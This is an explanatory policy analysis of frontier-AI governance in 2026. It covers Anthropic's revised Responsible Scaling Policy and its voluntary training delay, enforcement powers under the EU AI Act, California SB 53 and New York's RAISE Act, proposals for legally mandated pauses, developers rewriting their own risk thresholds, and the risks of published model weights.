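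In February 2026, Anthropic made a broader change with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set of safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes its more detailed safety goals as targets and grades its own progress on them, but it states that they are not "hard commitments" (Anthropic, 2026).

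Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report's assessment that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its highest safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

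The change also meant that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic may rarely have such a lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If three companies are that close and all follow the same rule, none of them has to pause, even if all three consider their safeguards inadequate.

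Although Anthropic is right that a promise nobody can keep is a poor one, a commitment to wait for safeguards against a danger is most useful when those safeguards are impossible to build, because it keeps the company from going ahead without them. The best argument for the change is that a less careful rival might take the lead if Anthropic stopped alone. This is an argument for a law that applies to every developer, which Anthropic now also wants.

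### Which laws can stop a release

The European Union has the strongest power of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and, where necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission will often be acting on a model that people already use.

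| Measure | Can an official stop a release? | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Assessing and reducing systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | No | Publishing and following a framework; reporting incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | Much the same, from January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | Internal controls and outside auditors, on a voluntary basis |

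The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments later removed this prohibition. Illinois SB 315 uses the same definition of a frontier model as California, but a definition alone does not give any official the power to stop a release.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own published framework. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered by this rule. The rule could still matter because it makes a voluntary promise enforceable once the developer puts it in that framework.

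However, both companies keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It is therefore uncertain whether California could penalise OpenAI for ignoring the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's separate compliance framework proves a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it needs to.

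The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for cyber, biological and other risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary.

Even mandatory testing may not stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. If CAISI had the staff to evaluate only 12 models a year on time and developers finished 20, eight could be released without a completed evaluation.

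### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Smaller research projects continue, and the company will wait longer if its safeguards are still inadequate in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

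*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the two measures as a single six-week delay to a release, but they restrict different things. Anthropic will resume releases when the classifiers improve, which could happen before or after it starts training the next model.

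No particular incident prompted the training delay, and Amodei describes such measures as voluntary. Anthropic chose to delay because its safeguards were inadequate, even though its policy no longer generally requires a pause for that reason. This suggests that a company may do more than its written rules require. But a company can also end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and outsiders have no rule to hold it to.

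### Pauses required by law

In the same essay, Amodei calls for legislation. He considers two ways to slow development: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, and blocking the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was necessary. He opposes a general halt to AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

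He also proposes that developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next generation. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research. The faster models are improving, the more a given wait slows development. If a generation normally takes 26 weeks and depends on help from the previous one, a 14-day wait adds about 8 percent and a 75-day wait about 41 percent. At the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold for automated research, a new generation every four weeks, a 75-day wait would nearly quadruple the time between generations.

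Critics doubt that the rest of the proposal would restrict much. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but expects that a company could write one that complied with the law without serving its purpose. He objects similarly to testing, which the leading developers already do, and wants Anthropic to explain how a bad result would stop anyone.

A power to block a model would answer part of this objection, but the law would then have to say what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. If the developer may go ahead, an understaffed regulator will let dangerous models through, and if the developer must wait for approval, the same regulator will hold back harmless ones. Under commitment law, a state that misses its deadline generally has to release the person. For a model with a suspected Critical capability, making the developer wait seems better, as long as the developer can appeal quickly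 to a court.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a mechanism for blocking dangerous deployments, along with safeguards to stop officials from abusing it, and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Without such safeguards, a president might block a model because its developer had criticised him. A law could reduce this risk by requiring each order to have a time limit and written reasons tied to a published threshold.

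### Developers that rewrite their own thresholds

A developer can change its own framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document". OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, 11 days after finding that Astra might be Critical. Axios notes that most of the text dates from 2023 and that models were only now approaching or reaching its highest thresholds.

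In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It designated Astra and GPT-6 Cyber without publishing an update, and does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. In the meantime, it has started using "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Outsiders therefore have to work out from separate posts which rules apply.

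Anthropic revises its thresholds too. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, which are the hardest to test.

There are good reasons to let developers revise thresholds. Drafters in 2023 could not know how models would develop, and a threshold that proves impossible to measure needs better wording. But a developer has the strongest reason to loosen a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it, and outsiders can't easily tell such a change from an honest correction.

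Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Critics can then compare the versions, but the new one may already be in force by the time they read it.

A stronger rule would let a company tighten a threshold immediately but make it wait, say, 90 days before loosening one, while outside reviewers published their opinion. The old wording would still apply to any model already in training. The company could still correct its mistakes, but it could not rewrite a threshold to release a model that was about to cross it.

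### Weights that nobody can recall

Almost every consequence described so far depends on the developer keeping control of the model, which it gives up when it publishes the weights. Even the EU's power to recall a model would apply only to the developer and the companies that distribute it openly.

A model may turn out to be more capable than it appeared in testing. OpenAI treats any single assessment as a lower bound on a model's capability and promises to reassess its evaluations as needed. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts when its developer releases it, and better tools raise this to 30 percent two years later. If the developer hosts the model, it can then classify the model as having crossed the threshold and add safeguards, but if it has published the weights, the new classification does not affect people who already have them.

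When OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment before the company publishes a model's weights, evaluators still use the same capability thresholds. It would be safer to set a lower threshold for publishing weights than for offering the same model through a website, with the gap based on how much earlier models improved after release.
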